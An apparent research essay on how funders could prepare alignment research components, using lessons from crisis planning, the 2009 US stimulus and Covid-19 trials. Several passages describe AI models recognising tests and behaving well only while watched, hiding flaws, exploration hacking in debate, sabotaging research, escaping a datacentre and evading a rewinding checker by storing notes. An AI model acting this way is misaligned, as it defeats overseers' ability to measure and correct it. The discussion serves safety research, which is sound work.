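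In the pilot, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and it treats the resulting ranking as tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing the deployed AI system qualified in 32%.

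Mengesha and colleagues studied how governments respond to crises, but a research funder can use the same method with different rows and columns.

| In crisis planning | In research preparation |
|---|---|
| Crisis scenario | One agenda, chosen under stated conditions |
| Government capability | Component, such as a course or a set of test models |
| Does the scenario create a need for it? | Would the team use it in the first six months? |
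| Could a government improvise it? | Could the team get it within weeks of the trigger? |
| Would the response fail without it? | Would the research be impossible without it? |
| Effectiveness | Months saved on the critical path |
| Side effects | Harm such as the leak of a dangerous model |

There is little reason to prepare an item in advance if a team could obtain it within weeks of the trigger, even if many agendas need it.

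Conditions other than the agenda also affect what a team will need. A funder might ask whether AI agents will do most of the research and whether developers will share their models' weights. Five agendas and these two yes-or-no conditions give 20 cases. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that raters give reasons before scores. Here, researchers in each agenda would describe their first six months before anyone rates a component.

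An unbalanced list of cases will distort the results. Of the 15 US planning scenarios from the mid-2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities planners derived from them. The *Shallow review* could mislead a funder in the same way, because it has one entry for debate and more than a dozen for methods that look inside models. If every entry counted equally, an interpretability tool would seem to serve many agendas when it serves one broad approach.

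Mengesha and colleagues do not assign probabilities to scenarios, because they want a method that does not rely on forecasts. They acknowledge that the mix of scenarios on their list then acts as a hidden set of weights. For a funder comparing a handful of agendas, it seems better to state the weights openly and check whether other plausible weights would change the ranking.

### Adversaria and Basinland

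Another condition to include is whether an AI system will work against attempts to align it. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, described two extreme possibilities in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up in *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*.

In Adversaria, alignment is a security problem. Training produces capable systems that exploit any gap between what their developers specified and what they meant, so safeguards must withstand the worst a system can do. Partial solutions are dangerous because they create a false sense of security.

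In Basinland, alignment is a search for good training outcomes. Training can lead to many patterns of behaviour, and if developers get a system close enough to a good one, automated methods and other AI systems can bring it the rest of the way. Developers can tolerate some error, and can combine several partial solutions into one that works. Irving does not know which possibility is closer to the truth, and thinks how developers train and deploy AI may help determine it.

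When a method almost always works, learning theory normally treats its remaining failures as random, but UK AISI's alignment team warns that a sufficiently advanced model could control when they happen. An error in one answer in a million is tolerable if it occurs at random, but much more worrying if the model can choose to make it in an answer that disables human oversight.

Compute, engineers and model access are useful in both worlds. Irving adds interpretability, which could support defences against the worst case and help describe good training outcomes. Irving also includes evaluations that provide evidence about which world we are in. The research questions in UK AISI's *Learning Theory* suit both worlds too, because they cover failures on unfamiliar inputs and failures caused by an adversary.

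Other components need changes to be useful in both Basinland and Adversaria. An evaluation that counts how often a model misbehaves suits Basinland, but in Adversaria the model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. A model organism with a simple flaw is also less useful in Adversaria, so a funder might order some that try to hide their flaws as well. Secure computing facilities are essential in Adversaria but only helpful in Basinland, so they would rank higher under a worst-case rule than under one that counts every scenario equally.

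Researchers also disagree about whether progress will come mainly from new ideas or from more resources. Irving hopes that a few ideas from other disciplines could transform alignment, just as a few made public-key cryptography possible, though he expects that several would have to fit together. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that alignment is not one clever idea away from being solved, and calls for ways to turn more compute into better honesty, monitoring and obedience to users' intentions. A new idea could make a detailed research plan obsolete, so a funder who is unsure which view is right has another reason to favour general-purpose resources, as Ord does.

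### An invented ranking

The unprepared programme described earlier has 4 months of planning, 8 of recruiting and training, 6 of building and 14 of serial research, and it finishes two months after its 24-month window closes. This example assumes that the evidence might favour any of five agendas, A to E, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10.

A training course in experimental methods would serve A to D but not E, which is theoretical. It would cut recruiting and training from 8 months to 5. Building takes 6 months, so it would become the slower task, and the total would be 4 + 6 + 14 = 24 months, which is just in time. A written plan for D alone would cut planning from 4 months to 1, for a total of 1 + 8 + 14 = 23 months, and a written plan for E would do the same for E.

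Suppose each item has a 0.7 chance of still being usable when the trigger occurs. An item's value is the chance that having it ready makes an otherwise late programme run on time.

| Item | Chance that the evidence favours an agenda it serves | Total time in months | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training course for A to D | 0.90 | 24 | 0.90 × 0.7 = 0.63 |
| Written plan for D | 0.15 | 23 | 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105 |
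| Written plan for E | 0.10 | 23 | 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.07 |

If the three items cost the same, the funder should buy the course first. The course serves D and three other agendas, so its advantage over the plan for D does not depend on the exact chances.

Once the course exists, the funder should buy the plan for E next, even though E is the agenda least likely to win. The plan for D would now make a difference only if the evidence favours D, the course is out of date and the plan is not. If the course and the plan age independently, the chance of this is 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.03. The plan for E still adds its full 0.07, because the course does not help with E. Since each purchase can change the value of the remaining items, the funder should recalculate after every purchase instead of valuing each item in isolation.

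The example leaves out the benefit of finishing early. A programme due to finish exactly on the deadline could easily overrun, whereas with both the course and a plan, D would need only 21 months. The example also gives every item the same chance of staying usable. The evaluation researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed expected to change little about their work if a new design still produced a language model, because they did not work with its internals. Interpretability and alignment researchers relied more on knowing a model's design, so some of their tools may go out of date sooner.

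### When an item for one agenda should come first

The simplest reason to prefer a specific item is its low cost. The plan for D is worth a sixth as much as the course, so it is better value if it costs less than a sixth as much. This is plausible, since a few researchers might write a plan in a couple of months, while a course needs teachers and students every year. Plans for all five agendas would together be worth 0.70. If each plan cost a fifth as much as the course, the set would be slightly better value than the course, even though the funder would expect to discard four of the five.

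Some specific items take so long to produce that nothing else can make up for their absence. Suppose D needs specialised test models, which raise its building time from 6 months to 12 and its total to 30. The course and the written plan together reduce that total only to 27 months. If the models are ready beforehand, the total returns to 26 months, and the course reduces it to 24. D therefore cannot finish on time unless the models are prepared in advance, and even then it needs a further saving, such as the course. For a funder who already has the course, the models are worth 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.07, because both the course and the models must still be usable.

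Negotiations can also have long lead times, and some opportunities disappear. Nardo thinks outside researchers could soon lose access to models comparable with those inside the companies, and that early precedents may be hard to reverse. A funder might reasonably pay for a time-sensitive negotiation before a more valuable item that will still be available next year.

The other exception is an item with no substitute. An interpretability team with good staff and enough compute cannot start if its agenda requires a particular model's weights and the developer refuses to share them. In the crisis-planning pilot, some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might be little better off than one with none. For an agenda like this, the funder should price the complete set, then either buy all of it or spend the money on other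 agendas.

### Are shared components too general to help?

The main objection to this approach is that anything general enough to serve several agendas is too general to save much time. A course that suits debate, interpretability and training methods might teach only what a competent recruit already knows. In the invented example, the course has to save at least two months of recruiting and training. If it saved only one, the total would be 25 months and the course's value would fall from 0.63 to zero.

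Both of the real matrices give the objection some support. The access that every research area used was available for anyone to buy, while the hardest access to get mattered mainly to one area. Similarly, the crisis-planning pilot found that mobilising institutions was useful in many scenarios but decisive in very few.

Templates are more promising because they provide a shared procedure and let the researcher fill in the specifics. Anthropic reports that evaluations of four behaviours across 16 models took only a few days with Bloom. Anthropic also makes Petri, a tool in which an AI agent tests another model through long simulated conversations. It says researchers can use Petri to test an idea about a model with only minutes of hands-on effort. UK AISI used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

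Petri has also helped researchers study an incident that it was not designed around. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the misaligned behaviour in all four steps of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The researchers built on Petri and gave an AI agent a high-level description of each behaviour, with little or no information about the incident itself. The agent invented a scenario, set a task for the model under test and simulated its surroundings, and another model judged the result.

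The result shows that a general tool can produce specific tests quickly once someone knows what to look for, but not that the tool would have revealed the problem beforehand. The four steps also needed very different numbers of trials, so a team might struggle to estimate the compute for such work in advance.

These examples all concern tests of behaviour, which are unusually easy to standardise because they need only a model's outputs. It is much less clear that a template could help as much with an interpretability study or a new theory. Because such tools shorten building, they save time only when building is on the critical path. In the example, cutting building from 6 months to 1 would help only if combined with the course, and together they would reduce the total to 23 months.

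The objection is therefore strongest against shared research plans and introductory courses, and weakest against templates for behavioural tests. It hardly applies to compute or access to the best models, which save time because they are scarce and do not have to suit a particular agenda. For everything else, a funder can run a small trial before paying for the full version. Teams from two agendas could each set up two similar small projects, one with the shared component and one without. If the component saves both teams only a few days, the funder should spend the money on something more specific.

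## What the 2009 US stimulus and Covid-19 research show about prepared projects

Alignment researchers have never fully concentrated their work on one approach after evidence came to favour it, so evidence about whether preparing for this works has to come from other fields. In 2009 the US government tried to spend a large sum quickly on projects that were supposedly ready to start. In 2020 medical researchers faced a new virus, and some of them had prepared for something like it. Neither group knew beforehand when it would have to act, and the medical researchers also didn't know which disease they would face.

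### Shovel-ready projects in the 2009 stimulus

In December 2008 President-elect Barack Obama met state governors and said that all of them had "shovel ready" projects, as Mediaite's *Fox News Digs Up Obama’s Past ‘Shovel Ready’ Remarks* later reported. Officials used the term for projects that could start quickly. The Recovery Act became law on 17 February 2009, with about $787 billion in spending and tax cuts. According to Construction Equipment Guide, a trade publication, there was early talk of work beginning within 90 or 120 days. The final law set a 120-day deadline for highway money, but states could meet it by committing funds, without starting construction.

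The Department of Transportation received $48.1 billion. By the end of 2009, it had committed 68% of this but spent only 16%, according to *Recovery Act* (2010), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. GAO's *Recovery Act* (2011) put spending at just over $28 billion, about 58% of the total, by 31 May 2011, more than two years after the law passed. These figures understate progress because the government generally pays after contractors finish the work. They also don't show the large differences between programmes.

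| Programme, at 31 May 2011 | Projects awarded | Projects completed | Share of committed money paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 12,931 | 8,124 | 74.2% |
| Main public transport grants | 1,010 | 170 | 62.6% |
| TIGER, a new competition for transport projects | 51 | 0 | 7.0% |
| High-speed rail | 78 | 0 | 3.5% |

Highway money went through an existing programme whose rules state officials knew. For TIGER and high-speed rail, the department first had to publish selection criteria, invite applications and judge them. But building a railway also takes longer than resurfacing a road, so familiar procedures can explain only part of the gap.

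Many of the delays came from wage rules, reviews and hiring, and had little to do with the design of the projects. The Act included money to make 593,000 homes more energy-efficient, under a programme that had existed for years. But contractors on this programme had to pay locally prevailing wages for the first time, and several states waited for the Department of Labor to work out the rates for every county, which took until September 2009. Officials in Michigan estimated that 90% of the homes there needed a historic preservation review, from an office with two employees. The District of Columbia needed six new staff to manage its share of the money and had hired none by late January 2010. By the end of 2009, contractors had finished about 9,100 homes across the country.

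So approvals and hiring determined how long the projects took, while the work itself was simple. In alignment research, the slow steps might be contracts for access to models, security checks and permission to recruit. A funder can test these procedures in advance by putting one small project through them. Some Illinois school districts waited several months for construction grants while the state worked out how to certify them, but once it had a process, approval usually took days.

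The label "shovel-ready" also caused trouble. County representatives told GAO that it had no official definition, and that some localities had applied it to projects whose background work was unfinished. Mississippi avoided this with a checklist. Before the Act passed, a state committee began looking for road projects that could go out to contractors by June 2009. It listed only projects that had detailed plans, environmental clearance, all the necessary land, and no pipes or cables in the way.

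The fastest spending went to work that had already been approved. More than 75% of the Department of Agriculture's new money for farm loans went to a backlog of loans that it had approved but could not fund, and it committed nearly all of the money within three weeks. The National Science Foundation gave most of its $3 billion to research proposals that it had received or reviewed by the end of September 2009. It had committed 80% of the money by then, but had paid out only 3% by the end of the year. An alignment funder could keep a similar queue of reviewed proposals at little cost. This would speed up funding decisions, but not the research itself.

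Rewarding readiness also affected which projects got money. By September 2009, improving and widening pavement accounted for 65% of states' highway commitments, according to ENR's *GAO Reports ARRA Highway Obligations Keep Rising*. Massachusetts generally passed over projects that needed permits from slow agencies. Streetsblog's *Obama's Frank Talk About the Tension of the Shovel-Ready Concept* (2009) quotes Obama acknowledging the problem that December. He contrasted repaving, which is easy to start but may repeat "the needs of the past", with more ambitious projects that require extensive planning. A research funder in a hurry would face the same temptation to fund work that is easy to start, such as tests of model behaviour, whether or not the evidence favoured it.

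The farm loans and the thousands of finished road projects suggest that some projects were ready, so Obama went too far when he concluded, by October 2010, that "there's no such thing as shovel-ready projects" (Halbur, 2010, *Obama Concedes Problems With "Shovel-Ready" Requirement*). But claims by people hoping for funds were a poor guide to which projects were ready.

### A vaccine design with one part missing

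Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine shows how much a team can prepare without knowing the exact target. Coronaviruses enter cells using a spike protein that changes shape in the process. A vaccine works better if it presents the immune system with the earlier shape. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and their collaborators had already found two small changes to the protein that hold it in that shape. These changes worked in the viruses that cause MERS and SARS, and in a third human coronavirus.

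They had also turned the modified MERS spike into an mRNA vaccine, which gives cells the genetic instructions for making a protein, and had shown that it protected mice from a lethal dose of the MERS virus. Manufacturers can produce mRNA within weeks, whereas producing the protein typically takes more than a year. By the start of 2020 the team therefore had a design and a production method, and lacked only the genetic sequence of the new virus.

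| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists release the sequence | 0 |
| By 15 January | Production for human use begins | 5 |
| 16 March | First human trial begins | 66 |
| 29 May | Second-stage trial begins | 140 |
| 27 July | Final-stage trial begins | 199 |
| 16 November | Moderna reports that the vaccine works | 311 |

The researchers inserted their two changes into the new sequence within a day. They saved more time by starting production while laboratory and animal tests continued. Scherer and Peck saw the same kind of overlap in weapons programmes, with the same risk of wasted money.

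Preparation did much less to shorten the testing, which took 245 of the 311 days. The last trial enrolled about 30,000 people, and researchers then had to wait for enough of them to fall ill (*A Scoping Insight on Potential Prophylactics, Vaccines and Therapeutic Weaponry* gives the trial's dates). *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports that the estimate of 94.1% effectiveness came from 196 cases. The team had cut setup time from more than a year to about two months, and most of what remained was serial research time.

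This design belongs with the templates, one of the four groups of components described earlier, because it had a fixed form with a blank for the sequence. The template was fairly narrow. Besides coronaviruses, 24 families of virus can infect people, and the two changes to the spike might not have helped against any of them, though the mRNA production method probably would have. Preparing for alignment in the same way would mean working through one realistic example from each broad family of agendas, in the hope that the approach eventually chosen resembles one of these.

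### Clinical trials prepared for influenza

The UK had prepared clinical studies for an influenza pandemic, and most of them proved useful for Covid-19. British funders paid for urgent research during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but some of it finished too late to have much effect on care. By contrast, a study funded in 2008 published results within weeks of the first British cases. *The UK's pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Beever and colleagues, 2019) describes how the National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a public funder, supported a set of studies in 2012 for the next influenza pandemic. The teams obtained permissions, arranged data collection and ran pilots where relevant. They then put the studies into "hibernation" until a pandemic began.

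One of these was ASAP, a trial of the steroid dexamethasone in people admitted to hospital. Whitham, Brittain and colleagues (2013) presented it as an "off the shelf" trial in *Randomised trials during a public health crisis, such as pandemic flu*. The team had already settled the drug, the dose and the hospitals. They would complete the setup by the end of 2013, review it every year, and recruit patients over six weeks once a pandemic was declared.

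The studies still needed work while in hibernation. Hospital administrators regularly tried to close them because their systems had no category for research without patients. One study relied on medical records software that doctors were gradually abandoning, so its team had to add a second system. ASAP's team rehearsed activating the study and found that it needed deputies for key staff, including the chief investigator.

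*The United Kingdom hibernated pandemic influenza research portfolio* (Simpson, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers activated eight of the nine studies when Covid-19 arrived. The ninth was to collect blood samples through a national household survey, which cancelled its fieldwork because of social distancing. The researchers had noted a year earlier that their study depended on the survey continuing through a pandemic. A plan for alignment research that depends on one AI company continuing to share its models has a similar weakness, and noting the weakness in the plan does not remove the need for a second source of models.

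ASAP never ran as a separate trial. The Nottingham Clinical Trials Unit, which coordinated it, explains that doctors needed a large trial of several treatments at once. That trial was RECOVERY, which took over ASAP's aims. RECOVERY is a platform trial, meaning researchers can add and drop treatments under a single protocol.

*Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that the investigators began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. Setup therefore took ten days from the start of drafting, or six from submission. (Other accounts give nine days.) The investigators stopped recruiting for dexamethasone on 8 June. On 16 June, 99 days after they began drafting, they announced that it reduced deaths. By then, 6,425 patients had taken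 part in that comparison (*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*).

The investigators could write a protocol in four days because much else was already in place. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces the design to a 1980s heart attack trial that minimized the work of enrolling each patient so that busy hospitals could take part. The UK also had a research network covering 176 hospital trusts, as *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* explains, and national health records later helped the team follow patients.

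According to *Impacts of COVID-19 on clinical research in the UK*, the government told all NIHR-funded staff on 16 March 2020 to prioritise nationally sponsored Covid-19 research, and the NIHR's network later paused setting up other studies. This is the closest either episode comes to late concentration, but officials concentrated staff on a set of studies, and RECOVERY left the choice of treatment open. An alignment funder could do something similar by first concentrating people on a common test of several agendas, provided the window was long enough for a second stage.

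It is hard to tell how much time ASAP's years of preparation saved. RECOVERY's initial phase also tested hydroxychloroquine, azithromycin and the HIV treatment lopinavir-ritonavir, none of which had a hibernated trial. The shared components, such as hospitals and research staff, therefore seem to have mattered more for speed than the plan for one drug. ASAP may also have helped by making the case for testing a steroid at all. Observational studies of influenza had linked steroids to more deaths, and without a trial already designed, the investigators might have prioritised something else.

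Researchers had prepared REMAP-CAP differently, by starting it before the pandemic. This platform trial tested treatments for pneumonia in intensive care, and its designers planned to redirect it if a pandemic came. When Covid-19 arrived, some hospitals were already using the protocol, so the team only had to add the new disease and the drugs for it. *Study‐design in pandemics* lists REMAP-CAP and RECOVERY among the three key trials that found effective treatments.

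A trial that is already running is less likely to go out of date than a hibernated one, but it needs funding every year. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* quotes Goossens and colleagues, who recalled "a low sense of urgency for pandemic preparedness" before 2020 and added that the project's payments to intensive care units could hardly compete with those from other studies. Such preparation is easier to sustain if it produces useful results in ordinary years, as it would for a small alignment team that used its own test models and software for current research.

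### Wrong assumptions and weak trials

The UK's general pandemic plans had the same narrow focus on influenza as the studies, but they fared worse. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the planners' failure to foresee symptomless spread made the response ineffective, and report that an official review called for preparation for a wider range of scenarios. The studies probably adapted better because they depended on facts that hold for many infections, such as that very ill people go to hospital. The general plans relied on a mistaken belief about how the disease would spread.

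Researchers preparing this work could therefore write down the assumptions each component depends on. A test model built to study lying might depend on AI systems still reasoning in readable text. If the preparations for several agendas share an assumption like that and it proves false, all of them could be spoiled, even though the agendas look diverse.

Research was also much weaker where no one had prepared trials. *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK* reviewed studies up to January 2024 on measures such as ventilation and testing people without symptoms. It judged the evidence on individual measures too weak to guide plans for the next pandemic. For 11 categories of measure, it found modelling studies but no trials or observational research in the UK population. The review recommends "sleeper" studies that researchers could activate in an emergency,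 which is the same idea as hibernation.

Speed alone did not guarantee useful drug research either. Many Covid-19 trials were too small to inform treatment, and some simple arithmetic shows why. About 25% of RECOVERY's patients died within 28 days, and the investigators wanted to detect a reduction of one-fifth, from 25% to 20%. Suppose a trial has 100 patients on the drug and 100 on usual care. The standard error of the difference in death rates, which measures how far chance typically moves it, is then

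√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.059,

or about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the 5-point benefit. RECOVERY planned for 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care, which cuts the standard error to about 1.1 points.

*Pandemic preparedness* recounts that doctors meanwhile gave many patients hydroxychloroquine because of laboratory results, publicity and political support, until the RECOVERY trial found that it did not work. If alignment research expanded in a rush, dozens of teams might likewise run small experiments on different models with different measures of success. A common protocol prepared beforehand would let them combine their results.

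### Where the comparison with alignment breaks down

In some respects, alignment researchers should find it easier to start quickly. Most of their experiments need no patients, factories or building permits, and a computer can run many of them overnight. If a new medical trial can enrol patients ten days after its first draft, starting alignment research within weeks seems possible, at least for teams that already have staff and access to models.

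RECOVERY's investigators only had to find out which existing drugs, including dexamethasone, worked. Moderna's researchers had to make a new vaccine, but they used a method that had already worked in animals against a related virus. No alignment agenda has yet produced a method that researchers know will work on AI systems much more capable than people, so the chosen agenda might need new ideas as well as more tests. RECOVERY's 99 days from protocol to result are therefore no guide to how long the alignment research itself would take.

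Medical researchers also had many patients to learn from. At the first peak, RECOVERY enrolled more than 400 a day, and each could provide a result within 28 days. Alignment researchers have only a few frontier AI models to study at any time, and those models share much of their design and training. Running many tests on one model may also reveal much less about its successor than about the model tested.

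The signal to begin was also clearer for Covid-19. The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, and hospitals were filling up. Evidence that one alignment agenda deserves most of the field's effort will probably be easier to dispute, and people who work on the other agendas will have reasons to do so.

The most serious difference is that alignment has no agreed test of success. Researchers can count how many people fall ill in a vaccine trial, and in RECOVERY they counted how many died. Alignment researchers can count how often a model misbehaves, but a model that recognises the test can misbehave less while it is being tested. They also can't compare many worlds that used debate with many that didn't to see which lost control of their AI systems. Even with its plans, models and recruits ready, an expanded programme might produce a lot of research without showing whether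 any of it worked.

Deciding in advance who will judge the results and what would persuade them could reduce this problem. Under the charter of RECOVERY's monitoring committee, experts independent of the investigators decided whether the evidence on deaths was strong enough to change treatment nationally and worldwide. They had no fixed numerical rule for stopping a treatment arm. Even so, according to Sandercock and colleagues, the UK's medicines regulator repeatedly asked the trial to suspend recruitment or reveal unfinished results, and the committee resolved these requests without disclosing the interim results on deaths. An alignment programme would need a similar body, but its job would be harder because it would also have to decide what to measure.

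## Writing research plans that new teams can start on

Medical researchers broadly agree on what a trial protocol has to contain, which probably helped investigators on the RECOVERY trial draft theirs in four days. Alignment researchers have no standard form for a research plan. They mostly give newcomers lists of open problems, which leave a new team with much of the planning still to do.

One example comes from the research agenda that UK AISI published in May 2025. In a debate between AI systems, an obfuscated argument is a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computation, so a dishonest debater can use one to avoid losing. UK AISI asks whether such arguments occur in practice and suggests developing a dataset to find out. The question is a good one, but a new team would still have to decide what the debates should be about, which models to use,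 how many debates to run, and how common obfuscated arguments would have to be to count as a problem. Newcomers could spend months on these decisions and still choose badly, although people who have worked on debate for years might make them in an afternoon.

### What a ready plan contains

A shovel-ready plan settles these matters in advance. It has six parts:

1. The claim that the research should establish or refute, and the larger argument that needs it.
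2. The subproblems, with a note of which ones have to wait for others.
3. The first experiments, with the models, data, code and compute they require.
4. The result that would count as success, which the planners choose before anyone has seen data.
5. The results that would end the work.
6. The skills the team needs, including which ones people can learn on the job.

A manager needs the second part to work out how many people can start at once. If eight of ten subproblems have to wait for the other two, hiring a hundred people in the first month would be a waste. The fifth part is the easiest to leave out and probably the hardest to add later, because after late concentration hundreds of people will have moved to the chosen agenda, and few of them will want to define a result that would end their work on it.

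Mathematical problems need much less preparation than empirical ones before a new team can start on them. One entry in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* concerns a proof about debate that relies on an extremely slow algorithm. The Institute suspects that the slowness is unavoidable, and asks specialists to prove this or find a counterexample. This request already specifies what would settle the question either way, and a complexity theorist needs only pen and paper to start.

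### From a safety argument to a list of problems

UK AISI's alignment team developed a method for producing problems that outsiders can work on. The team first writes a safety case sketch and marks the steps that nobody can yet support. It then restates each gap as a problem in an existing field, such as game theory or machine learning. Finally, it seeks out and funds specialists in that field who have never worked on alignment.

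The team started from the argument because it is hard to see how pieces of alignment research depend on one another. The team thinks that without a map of these dependencies, researchers tend to choose problems that are elegant or easy to test, and neglect others that the whole argument needs.

Pfau (2025), speaking as a member of the team in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explained that test datasets cannot cover every situation a model will meet, and that a full proof that a model always obeys its specification seems out of reach. The team therefore aims for a proof that a training method would produce an honest system if training ran to completion, plus measurements suggesting that it did run to completion.

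### The debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* applies the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results. One copy of the agent answers developers' questions but cannot run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

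The developers train the agent through prover-estimator debate, in which one AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. The developers must defend four claims to argue that the trained agent is safe.

| Claim | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play | A way to rule out exploration hacking |
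| Debaters who play that well are wrong in only a small share of cases | A protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments under realistic conditions, and human judgements that are reliable enough |
| The error rate stays low in use, because training continues | Better methods for using continued training to keep the system honest |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | A way to extend the argument to settings where a single error could be disastrous |

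The fourth claim depends on how much damage one decision can do and how many decisions the system makes before its next round of training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bad answer wastes at most $2,000 of research and the system gives 300 answers between rounds. The worst loss in that time is $600,000, which a large AI company could bear. But if one answer could help a model escape from the datacentre, even a very low error rate would be too high.

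The argument needs all four claims, but researchers can work on them at the same time. The second claim is about debaters who play well, so it doesn't help if training never produces such debaters. A complexity theorist can still improve the protocol while someone else studies whether training converges, each assuming that the other will succeed. Sketching the argument can therefore shorten the critical path, because it shows which steps depend on each other only logically and can be worked on in parallel.

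Exploration hacking threatens the first claim. A debater might know a strong counterargument but never use it, so training never reinforces it. Its scores would then level off as if it had reached its best play. Such a model should behave differently in some slightly altered context, so researchers could search for text that reveals the difference. UK AISI calls this subproblem "eliciting bad contexts". It gives interpretability researchers a much narrower goal than explaining an entire network, and debate protocol designers can assume a solution and continue their own work.

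The sketch lists several other ways to address exploration hacking. In one, developers freeze a debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's rewards hardly fall, that is some evidence that it was not holding back.

### How many problems were ready

In its 2025 post about the agenda, UK AISI claimed that there were already enough problems for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. It said most of the questions did not depend on progress elsewhere, and that people could understand them without knowing the full argument for debate. This would partly answer Soares's complaint that alignment researchers do not "stack", because each newcomer could pursue a separate problem and still contribute to a common argument.

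The same post described many of the listed problems as "not concrete enough to work on yet". So the tenfold figure seems to refer to how much work there was to do, much of which someone still had to write up as concrete problems.

The Institute's page on complexity theory goes further. Most entries have a summary, a reason the problem matters, some example subproblems and suggested reading. But the subproblems vary a lot in how specific they are. In one, specialists would try to improve a known bound on the computation that debate requires, or show that it can't be improved. Another is the question "Are there good protocols for training a prover?" The entry on entirely new approaches to alignment has no subproblems.

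One reader of the post did not expect debate to work, but was glad that some of the subproblems would be useful anyway. The team agreed that this was important, and Pfau had already said he hoped that someone could replace debate with another oversight method and arrive at the same subproblems. He seems to have been mostly right, since only the second of the four claims is specific to debate. Any method that trains a system on a reward requires showing that training converged, that good behaviour lasts and that the remaining errors are tolerable. A funder can therefore commission plans for these subproblems before choosing among such methods, though the plans would be much less useful for agent foundations.

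The reader also thought that some ideas on the list were too big to define first and apply later. One was "systematic human error", since in a detailed enough model almost any mistake is systematic. The team responded by assuming only that human judges are wrong on some small fraction of questions, and that nobody knows which. A protocol could then check whether reversing that fraction of answers would change the outcome and, if so, report the outcome as uncertain. This is still a large assumption about people, but a specialist can start work on it.

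### What the Alignment Project has paid for

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund work on these problems. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 from a total of £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

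The problems attracted specialists from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what developers might gain by making a system forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make its results easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

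Turning a published problem into a project still took time. The UK AISI timetable gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to complete a full application with a research sponsor, working out how they would carry out the project, what it would cost and how it would help. The Institute aimed to decide by mid-November, but the UK government announced the first grants only on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the launch, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A process that long would use up more than half of a one-year response window, which strengthens the case for a queue of reviewed proposals.

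At least two papers have come out of the grants so far. One of them, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), is an empirical study of an extra stage of training meant to make good behaviour carry over to new situations. The Alignment Project funded it together with the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

The other is a better test of the Institute's method, because it comes from specialists in cryptography and related theory. Debate normally assumes that at least one of the two AI systems is truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, avoid this assumption by saving an AI model's state and restoring it later. A checker asks the model about one part of its work, rewinds it and asks about another part. The model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first question, because it has no memory of that question. In a small experiment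 with a classifier of handwritten digits, the checker needed about 76 queries, while repeating the largest calculation directly would have taken 67 million.

The method works only if errors in a small fraction of the individual judgements would not change the final answer. It also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the checker does not rewind.

Guan and colleagues took one of their requirements from UK AISI, which had written that results of this kind must hold for any source of judgement the system consults, even one that nobody can inspect. By publishing this, the Institute in effect gave outsiders part of a definition of success that they could check their own proofs against. One paper is limited evidence, and its digit classifier is very far from a frontier model, but adding such a sentence to a plan takes very little effort.

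Several members of the Institute's alignment team have since left. In June 2026 they founded a nonprofit, Resolution, with researchers from Timaeus, a group that applies mathematical learning theory to alignment. The Institute had expected to reopen applications that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The departures and the change of plan may be unrelated. But people change jobs, and a plan that only its authors can explain may be useless by the time of the trigger. A funder can check for this by giving the plan to someone who did not write it and seeing whether they can start.

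### Plans for automated researchers and for emergencies

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what should happen if the US government brought advanced AI development into a single project. She recommends giving each alignment agenda its own team and merging teams if one direction looks especially promising, which would concentrate effort late and inside one organisation. She also wants the project to compile research agendas and experimental protocols in advance, for AI systems to carry out once they can do much of the research themselves. A board of technical experts would have to approve the plan and limits on the AI systems' authority.

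The proposal makes sense because there will be very strong pressure to use automated researchers to improve capabilities. If safety teams have no work ready for them when they arrive, other teams will. Automated researchers would also need little recruiting or training, so planning would account for a larger share of the remaining setup time.

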